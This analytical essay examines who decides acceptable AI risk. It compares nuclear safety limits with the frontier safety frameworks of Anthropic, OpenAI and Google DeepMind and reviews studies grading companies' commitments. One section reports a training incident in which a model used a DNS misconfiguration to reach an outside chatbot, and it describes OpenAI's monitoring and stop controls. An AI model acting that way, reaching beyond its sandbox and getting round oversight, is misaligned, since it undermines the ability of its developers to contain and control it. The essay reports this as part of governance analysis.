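Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies have taken over the decision about how safe is safe enough, which regulators, legislators and the public made for earlier technologies. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry.

Khlaaf and West distinguish risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will bear, from a risk threshold, the level above which somebody must act. Society has to settle its tolerance before anyone can properly set a threshold. They cite Starr, who held that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk, and that letting experts make the decision is a mark of autocracy. On their account, elected representatives, regulators and experts deliberated broadly over the thresholds for nuclear power, even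 during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Nobody has done this for AI, so developers and AI safety organisations have filled the gap, justifying their choices by a race with China and by existential dangers that Khlaaf and West consider speculative.

Part of their evidence is how companies use safety engineering terms. Engineers traditionally use a safety case to show that a system meets a threshold somebody has already set. They object that Google DeepMind's framework used a safety case to help define the threshold itself. They also criticise companies for claiming that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a probability. They want new bodies, drawing on civil society, legislatures and the judiciary, to decide how many deaths society will accept, and in what circumstances.

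Most of their examples are military, such as systems that recommend targets. These systems have a definite job, and engineers have long-established standards for testing them. Those standards are harder to apply to general-purpose models, which have no single use to test against. Their argument about who should decide does not depend on their scepticism about existential risk. Somebody who thinks AI could kill everyone has even more reason to object to a private company deciding how much risk is acceptable.

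The nuclear precedent was only partly democratic. Congress left "adequate protection" undefined, and American regulators licensed reactors for decades before they stated a numerical goal. Appointed commissioners set that goal after hearing from the public. In 1981, Chauncey Starr, then at the Electric Power Research Institute, went beyond measuring risk and proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 1 death per 10,000 people a year, with a design target of 1 in 100 million. He made this proposal after workshops that included public interest groups, and the regulator could reject it and had no reactors to sell. An AI developer that sets its own threshold, by contrast, has a product whose release depends on the result.

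### The case for letting developers choose

Defenders of the developers can reply that AI lacks the failure data that other industries use to set limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that aviation rules limit the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can test an aircraft's parts and count its accidents, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Developers therefore tend to use capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do rather than on the likelihood and severity of harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers some support for this approach, noting that AI risks may be closely tied to capabilities or fields of knowledge, whereas the harm from a chemical spill follows directly from the spill.

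Nuclear regulators set limits on accidents that had hardly ever happened, and they relied on calculations with large gaps. Britain's Health and Safety Executive judged that human error and other factors it could not quantify would raise the probability of a large release by less than a factor of ten. Advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected independent estimates of the same risk to differ significantly. But the commission left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. Much of what people fear from AI resembles sabotage more than an accident: a terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon, or a model that works against its makers. A limit like the one on reactor accidents would be very hard to check for these dangers.

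Unreliable forecasts are a good reason to doubt that a developer could prove it met a numerical limit, but they don't justify letting the developer choose the limit. HSE's policy is to require stricter measures as uncertainty grows, and to consider banning an activity whose benefits cannot justify its risks. A legislature could adopt the same policy for AI even without reliable forecasts. It could also require developers to state their own best estimates of the risk, which can at least show how uncertain the experts are.

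Capability thresholds also involve value judgements. Many developers consider marginal risk, the extra danger a model adds to a baseline, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that they use different baselines. A model may add little danger compared with a rival already on sale, but a great deal compared with a world that has neither. If each company uses its competitors as the baseline, every release can seem to add little danger while the total danger grows.

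A second objection is that the public judges small probabilities badly. When psychologists asked students and members of the League of Women Voters how common 41 causes of death were, they tended to overestimate dramatic causes such as homicide and underestimate less dramatic ones such as diabetes. The Australians' conflicting answers on AI may reflect the same weakness. British experts made this objection in the 1980s. HSE recalled that many thought the numbers were too difficult for most people, and others said the public only wanted to believe there was no risk at all.

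HSE published the numbers anyway and explained them. It told readers that one in a million is the chance of picking one particular grain from a pound of sugar. It also insisted that the final judgement belonged to "the people who have to bear the risks", with the best technical advice available to them. It is sensible for experts to estimate how likely a disaster is and for the public to decide whether the benefits justify the risk. People who fear radiation more than electrocution, or an imposed danger more than a chosen one, are expressing a preference that can't be proved wrong with statistics. This division isn't perfect, because people who can't picture the difference between 5% and 0.5% can't sensibly choose between them. They need explanation and time to think, which a telephone poll doesn't provide.

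The most persuasive reply is that AI development moves faster than standard-setting. The NRC took seven years after Three Mile Island to adopt its goals, and Khlaaf and West concede that such work can take decades, while AI developers release new models every few months. A company that declines to name a threshold still accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, just as regulators did when they licensed reactors before 1975. Until public standards exist, a published threshold is better than an unstated one because outsiders can at least argue with it.

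This justifies a provisional choice, and nuclear regulation offers a model for one. In 1976, at the request of Congress, the NRC's advisers proposed an interim limit of one serious accident per million reactor-years. By a serious accident they meant one with consequences like the crash of a mid-sized airliner. The NRC also labelled its 1983 goals a trial. A developer could set a provisional limit by stating in figures the risk it is accepting, explaining its reasons, and submitting both to a public body with the power to change the figures. Without that last step, an interim threshold can become permanent because nobody else has chosen one.

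### Asking the public about AI

Governments and developers have both tried to bring the public into decisions about AI. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, brought together 60 randomly chosen residents. They met over three weekends, heard from experts and wrote recommendations for Europe's policy on AI. They could do little to shape the AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject, because negotiators had agreed on it the previous December.

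Anthropic's exercise had a more direct effect on a model. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on one another's proposals online and could add their own. Anthropic turned the most widely supported proposals into a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with the constitution the company had written itself. A model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in tests than one trained on the company's version, and otherwise performed about as well. Anthropic kept its own constitution for its commercial models, but later added a principle from the exercise about respect for disability rights.

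OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to design democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to difficult requests, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It found broad agreement. Where people disagreed with the document, OpenAI adopted some changes and declined others. In both companies' exercises, the developer chose the questions and decided which answers to use.

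None of these exercises asked people how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept. Most dealt with how a chatbot should behave, such as whether it should take sides in politics. A 2023 project by the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI came closer by asking roughly 1,000 Americans to rank what mattered most in making AI safe. But a ranking shows which dangers people want developers to work on first, and a model can still be too dangerous even if developers follow that order.

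Public participation changed the British nuclear limits because HSE had published a number that people could dispute. HSE invited comments on its 1988 document and published every one. Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, then examined the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and proposed 1 in 100,000 instead. HSE kept the older figure as the maximum for industry generally, but in 1992 it adopted Barnes's figure as the benchmark for new nuclear power stations.

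## What do developers commit to, and how much is left to their discretion?

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use capability thresholds rather than limits like HSE's. The protection the frameworks offer therefore depends on who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough.

### Biological weapons in three frameworks

All three companies have thresholds for biological weapons, so their policies on that danger are easy to compare. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, has two. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. Anthropic already applies the protections for this threshold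 and promises to maintain or improve them. They include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), special access for vetted users, and payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks.

The second threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists. Here Anthropic recommends more to the industry than it promises to do itself. It says developers should have security strong enough to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing or misusing the model. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections "at least as strong as" those for the first threshold to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

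OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has two levels. In the thresholds METR quotes, a model is "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering or synthesis process without human intervention. OpenAI commits not to release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development.

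Because the baseline is fixed at 2021, a model can't fall below the threshold merely by being no more dangerous than a competitor already on sale. Anthropic uses a similar baseline for new weapons, comparing a world with its models to one with only the best AI of 2023.

OpenAI published this version of the framework in April 2025 and was still applying it in August 2026, when it said that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. By then it was also rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

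Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. METR compared version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework with the others in December 2025. In that version, a model reaches the level for biological and similar weapons if the help it gives people with low to medium resources causes additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm combines how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be, so this definition is closer to a measure of risk than the other two. But the threshold doesn't include a figure for "severe".

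| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Meaningful help for novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help that adds expected harm at severe scale |
| Test | No test fixed in advance; staff argue from the evidence | Staff report on whether the model has crossed the threshold | Evaluations meant to bring out a model's full abilities |
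| Safeguard | Today's filters, access controls and security, or better | Whatever "sufficiently" minimises the risk before release | Security against theft and limits on use |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and a trust | Chief executive or a delegate, who may reject the safety group's advice | Intends to have internal oversight |
| What outsiders get | A risk report every three to six months, with redactions; outside review in some cases | Findings published with each frontier release | Intends to have external oversight |

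None of the tests in the table gives an outsider a score to look up. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, which helps explain why Zvi Mowshowitz found no cut-off in its latest system card. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's staff write one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards, and the internal Safety Advisory Group uses both to recommend whether to release the model.

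At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive usually makes the final decision. Anthropic's experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether it is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. The decision needs approval from both bodies only if it relies heavily on the model's marginal risk compared with other companies' models. This requirement partly addresses the worry that developers can use one another as an excuse, although both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

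OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group. It can approve or reject the group's recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. OpenAI states that leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", or hold up a decision by refusing to finish its review.

Anthropic gives outsiders risk reports as well as system cards. In the risk reports, it must explain why it believes the benefits justify the danger, and it must disclose that it has redacted something even when it won't reveal the content. Outside reviewers see a nearly complete version and may publish criticism as long as they leave out confidential details. The trust must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company.

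However, Anthropic requires this review only when a report both covers a model that has crossed a separate threshold for automating AI research and omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the risk. A model could therefore cross both biology thresholds without triggering a compulsory review. The trust can still request one, so its willingness to do so matters more than the rule.

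### "Must", "will" and "may"

These documents mix kinds of statement that are easy to confuse. "Must" expresses an obligation, which is binding only if someone other than the writer can enforce it. "Will" expresses a promise, or sometimes a plan. "May" leaves the choice open.

Anthropic says it "will" publish a risk report every three to six months, a firm commitment that outsiders can easily check. On biological weapons, it says it expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends to the industry but can't guarantee this because attackers adapt. This is a forecast, so the company could fall short without breaking a commitment. Its undertaking to "aim to minimize" redactions commits it only to trying. It "may" redact for reasons that "include but are not limited to" legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy, so it could also redact for reasons not listed.

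A firmly worded commitment can also leave the developer discretion through its conditions. OpenAI's rule is that it does not release High models until it has sufficiently minimised the risk, but its leadership decides what is sufficient, so in a close case release is largely at their discretion. Anthropic commits that if it is clearly ahead of its rivals with a highly capable model, it will delay as long as it takes to make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. But Anthropic judges whether it is ahead, and it can stop delaying once it believes it no longer has a significant lead.

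Other promises are explicitly targets. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of "public goals" on which it grades itself. One goal was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters that matched what its bug bounty participants could find together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties run on its biological weapons filters between April and September, and reached the goal nearly three months early. A company that sets a deadline and publishes the result is easier to criticise than one that merely promises to work on the problem, but Anthropic both set this goal and decided that it had met it.

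Laws make some commitments binding. California requires companies to comply with the frameworks they publish, but each company writes its own, so vague wording leaves it with less to comply with. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep their voluntary frameworks separate from the documents they use to meet legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties such as those under the EU's AI Act, while its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently and go beyond what the law requires. A company could therefore break a promise in the voluntary document without necessarily breaching the legal one.

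### A study of what OpenAI's framework allows

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) graded these differences systematically in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance theory, which began in psychology as a way to describe what an object makes possible for the people who use it. A football, for example, makes a game possible, but only for people who know how to play and want to.

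The researchers asked what OpenAI's policy makes possible for the company's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. For each relevant passage, they asked whether the policy allows, encourages, discourages, requests, demands or refuses an action. Demanding and refusing are the strongest because users can't work around them. To see which risks the policy covers, they compared it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 categories.

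They found that the framework requests evaluations for a small minority of these risks and does not require any. It prioritizes biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, but covers even these areas only partially. For example, it requests tests of whether a model could help make a biological weapon, but not of whether it could help make lethal autonomous weapons or powerful conventional explosives.

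The researchers also concluded that the framework allows the chief executive to release models more dangerous than its thresholds suggest, especially if other developers do so. They based this on the decision rules described above, including the leadership's power to reject the safety group's advice. They concluded that the framework does not guarantee any practice for reducing risk.

That conclusion is right, but less damning than it sounds. The researchers themselves point out that the framework is physically just a PDF. No voluntary document can demand anything in their sense, because its owner can always set it aside. Anthropic's policy would fail the same test, so the grade can't distinguish a careful framework from a careless one. The detailed findings about who can overrule whom are more useful, because companies could write those rules differently.

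The study overstates one finding. It says that the framework "encourages" OpenAI to release models with a "Medium" ability to cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The evidence is that OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium ratings from this version, explaining that they had no operational role in its work. OpenAI had earlier released its o1 model with a Medium rating for biological and chemical threats. Dropping the rating removes a warning label and leaves the company free to release such models, which on the study's scale sounds more like "allows" than "encourages".

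Reading the framework's text also can't show what happens inside the company. The study marks most of the 24 categories as ones the framework only "allows" OpenAI to evaluate, but OpenAI may well test for many of them. Nor can the wording show whether the chief executive has ever rejected the safety group's advice, or whether the group softens its advice because he might. Finding out would require seeing the group's recommendations and the decisions that followed. The study does establish how much OpenAI could do, or leave undone, without contradicting its published policy.

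### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

A year after the study, OpenAI was stricter than its framework required. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported. It took both steps because of the July breach of Hugging Face's systems and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. The framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so this first pause went only a little beyond the rule.

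The second pause is better evidence. On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training on a search task found a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff did not stop the job until about two and a half hours later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating all its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers.

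The framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, and nothing in them obliged OpenAI to stop all that work for 11 days because of one faulty setting. One could argue otherwise, since a leak suggests that the safeguards weren't good enough. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors because of the pause and didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

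The incident also exposed a weakness in the August rules, which said that OpenAI staff should pause a suspicious activity if they couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If that rule covered the September alarm, the response took far too long by OpenAI's own standard.

OpenAI has since tightened the procedure. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November, describes several layers of protection, so that the failure of one need not lead to harm. A central system called Control Room can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a stop function into an experiment. But somebody must first give the order, so Control Room would not have helped much with the delay of two and a half hours. A second change addresses that delay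 more directly by stopping a training job automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet.

OpenAI also described what it checks before letting more people use a model. During training, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet be sure how the model will behave. Before employees use the model for ordinary work, staff test whether it tries to get round restrictions, partly by replaying records of earlier programming tasks. Allowing employees to use it is a large step because the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before a public release, OpenAI adds automated attacks on the safeguards and, for its most capable models, testing by outsiders.

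Safety cases are at an earlier stage. On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. By November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. Until it publishes the framework, outsiders can't tell how strong an argument must be for training to continue.

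Much of the new system is still discretionary. OpenAI says it investigates every safeguard failure and discloses failures where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if colleagues disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. OpenAI also chose when to end the September pause, and the public's information about it comes from the company. The pause shows that OpenAI will sometimes accept a delay that its published rules don't clearly require, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do if a pause had to last six months, or if a rival were about to release a better model.

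In November, Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January, without an explicit obligation to do so. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted stronger safeguards first, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller experiments continued. Anthropic (2026) explains in its notes on an April policy change that it added a sentence to make clear that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, though this also leaves it free not to.

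### Why developers want discretion

Developers' first reason is that the science changes too fast for fixed rules. Anthropic's experience gives this some support. Its 2023 policy called for tests every three months and a safety margin that would let developers scale a model up sixfold before it became dangerous. A year later the company reported that one round of tests had been three days late, that the schedule encouraged rushed work, and that no technique could predict the margin with confidence. It lengthened the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. It has since stopped listing in advance the safeguards that future models will need, because it found such lists "overly rigid", and now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe.

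Following a rule that nobody knew how to apply would not have made anyone safer. But Anthropic acknowledges that, under the replacement, developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument. METR reported in December 2025 that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, still relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks in their frameworks. A benchmark can go out of date, but until then outsiders can compare a model's score with the published limit. Fast-moving science is a better reason to revise the tests often than to let the company that wants to release the model decide, case by case, what counts as passing.

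Security is the second reason. A detailed report on how attackers got past a filter for biological weapons could help other attackers, and a full description of a company's defences could help a thief. Anthropic lists public safety among its grounds for redaction. Since July, it has shared unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, because some of the information is sensitive.

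This justifies secrecy towards the general public but not towards everyone. Under Anthropic's own rules, outside reviewers sign confidentiality obligations, read nearly everything and publish their conclusions, including their opinion of the redactions. If that is safe enough when a model can automate AI research, it is hard to see why security would prevent the same review of biological weapons risks. The better explanation may be that the practice is new. Anthropic calls it an experiment and says that no well-established organisations exist to carry it out.

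The third reason, competition, has influenced the content of the frameworks the most. Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company gave up that unconditional promise in February 2026. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the company that stopped loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

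The argument is strongest against a promise to pause for as long as it takes. It is weaker against shorter pauses, since OpenAI's 11-day pause suggests that a leading company can survive one. It also doesn't explain why a developer should keep discretion over matters that barely affect its position in the race, such as telling the public whether the chief executive overruled the safety staff. The argument holds only if the company making it is more careful than the rivals who would overtake it, and every developer can believe that about itself. Anthropic admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", though it considers that situation likely enough to prepare for.

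Both companies say that common rules would solve the problem. Amodei wants federal law to require testing and audits, with a regulator able to block a dangerous release. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model passes an agreed level of ability, but they left open who would enforce this. Common rules would remove the competitive reason for discretion, so companies that cite this reason have given legislators an argument for reducing that discretion.

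Some of Anthropic's promises depend on what its rivals do. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a convincing case for that model's safety, it will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay its own models until it does. To check this, Anthropic would need information from inside those companies, which also decide for themselves what to disclose. It concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell.

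## Do developers keep the promises they publish?

Most of the evidence about whether an AI company kept its commitments comes from the company itself, so outsiders have trouble checking on Anthropic, just as Anthropic has trouble checking on its rivals. Researchers have still found ways to measure whether developers keep their promises, mainly by comparing what they promised with what they later published.

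Breaking a published promise is different from rewriting it or never making it, though critics often treat all three as the same offence. xAI, which makes the Grok models, broke a promise in 2025. Its framework committed it to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card (also called a system card), as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic rewrote a promise in February 2026, when it removed the pledge to pause from its policy. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published a safety framework, but they broke no such promise because they never signed the 2024 Seoul pledge to publish one. Six companies that did sign, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), had not published one either, so they broke a promise, as xAI did.

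A fine for breaking a promise doesn't apply to a company that amends the promise first, and it may encourage companies to promise less.

### The White House commitments

The eight commitments that companies made to the White House starting in July 2023 are the oldest set that researchers have scored. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, presented at a conference on AI ethics in 2025. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions taken from the original wording, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations. They answered the questions for each of the 16 signatories, using evidence the company had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately answered all 480 questions and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

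The average company met just over half of the 30 points. OpenAI met 25, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect that the first group was already doing more of what the commitments required. If so, the scores partly measure what companies would have done anyway. The researchers recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment, which nobody can tell from the present evidence.

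Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Signatories had promised good cybersecurity for unreleased weights, a programme to detect threats from insiders, and access only for staff who need it. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three points.

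The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which can't be right. If 11 companies scored zero and none of the other five scored full marks, the average could not exceed 21%. If Google and Amazon, the two remaining companies, met one point each, the average is 17%.

A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence. Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish how they met them, and a company with excellent security might say little about it for fear of helping thieves. Several of the companies that scored zero also hardly develop models of their own. The 17% therefore shows how little most companies published that the public could check, not how often they broke the promise. But the need for secrecy can't explain all of the silence, because at least one company disclosed something on each of the three points.

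Some high scores are just as hard to interpret. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them passed automatically, since they don't make models that produce either. Meta received credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The researchers gave the credit because the commitment says only that companies will work on "protecting children", and almost any constructive step satisfies it.

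### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

In a study done at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, Stelling and colleagues measured how much the safety frameworks of 12 companies promise. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". For each of the 780 scores, the researchers published their reasons and the passage they relied on.

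Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8%. The researchers also calculated how well a company could do with practices already in use. If it matched the highest score any company achieved on each criterion, it would score 54% under the same weights, three times the median.

| Area | Median company | Best practice found anywhere | Gap, in percentage points |
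|---|---|---|---|
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | 22 |
| Overall | 18% | 54% | 36 |

Companies have the least excuse for the gap in governance. The science of testing models may be immature, but appointing a senior risk officer or involving internal auditors requires no new science. The median score for having a risk officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. In risk analysis, by contrast, even the best practice is poor. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Nuclear regulators spent years agreeing on an acceptable level of risk.

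The low totals partly reflect the standard the researchers chose, which they call aspirational and which comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. The median of 18% measures how far AI companies are from a standard they had not agreed to meet. Comparing them with other AI companies' best practice is fairer because at least one company has already committed to each item.

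The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that came third overall and second on governance. If G42 set the highest mark on any criterion, the 54% partly reflects the scorers' own drafting. The researchers also scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

Like Coggins and colleagues in their study of OpenAI's framework, the researchers scored documents rather than conduct, so a company that promises a great deal and does nothing will score well. The researchers also checked whether a practice was present without judging its quality, so a company could earn marks for a threshold set far too high to catch a dangerous model.

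xAI shows how a company can stay just outside the category of a broken promise. A draft of its framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests were above the draft's thresholds. The final framework appeared the next month without those thresholds. xAI can say that a draft binds nobody. Anyone who had relied on the draft would have learned from the final version only that the limits had gone, because the company published no explanation.

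### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, grades what companies do as well as what they write. For its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators covering testing, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for preventing AI from escaping human control, governance and openness. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey. Each reviewer gave letter grades for each area, and the institute averaged them.

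| Company | Grade | Score out of 4.3 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The letter grades are less precise than the numerical scores. On the institute's scale a B- is worth 2.7 and a C+ 2.3, and the institute evidently rounds down. Anthropic was four hundredths of a point short of a B-. OpenAI, which had a C+ in the previous edition, fell two hundredths short of keeping it. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether such small differences are larger than the disagreements among reviewers.

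The four companies that did not answer the survey ranked in the bottom four. A company that cares little about safety may also be less likely to answer, but the scoring method also lowers the scores of companies that don't answer, because reviewers have less evidence about them and taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators. This effect is probably modest, since Z.ai answered and scored only a hundredth of a point higher than Alibaba, which did not.

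The institute's own politics affect the scoring too. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. A company that disagrees with the ban loses marks even if it is careful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* adds that several of the reviewers, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, are prominent in warning about advanced AI. Such a panel is likely to mark severely. Severe marking affects the companies' ranking less than their scores, because the same people judged every company.

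Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights and let customers build their own safety controls. It also argued that openly available models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. That may be a fair objection to some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral didn't publish the safety framework it promised at Seoul, since a company can publish both its weights and its policy.

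The index also grades companies on matters about which they may have promised nothing, such as military use and how they respond to deaths that families blame on chatbots, so a C+ doesn't measure how many promises a company kept. Its most relevant finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold. The reviewers thought this had undermined frameworks across the industry. Readers who don't share the institute's views can still check whether the pledges changed by comparing the old and new versions of the frameworks.

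### What companies say when they rewrite a framework

Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute made that comparison for the whole industry in *Silent Revision* (2026). He collected every public version he could retrieve of the frameworks of the 12 developers that have one, along with any explanations the companies had published for their changes. Seven of the developers had issued at least two numbered or dated versions. He then traced individual commitments through 12 revisions, recording 710 entries.

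He counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly the company is bound, what it discloses or what follows from a bad result. For each material change, he asked whether someone reading only the company's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. If so, he classed the change as announced. He classed it as partly announced if the explanation identified the commitment or its type but not how it had changed, and as silent if the explanation did not identify even the type.

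The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader could not have identified from the company's explanation. It has two forms, depending on how one treats the partly announced changes:

- Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes when it moved from version 2.2 to version 3.0 in February 2026. It announced 28, partly announced 31, and did not announce 27. The rate of unannounced changes is 67% (58 of 86) on the strict measure, which includes partly announced changes, and 31% (27 of 86) on the lenient measure, which excludes them.

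The removal of the pause commitment, which made headlines, was among the 28 changes that Anthropic announced. In one of the silent changes, the company dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards but did not yet have a threshold. It also moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document, and its explanation did not link the commitments to that document. One partly announced change ended a rule that a model needed a full assessment after a fourfold jump in "effective compute", a measure of the computing power and better methods behind it. Anthropic announced its new schedule of risk reports but did not say that it had dropped this rule.

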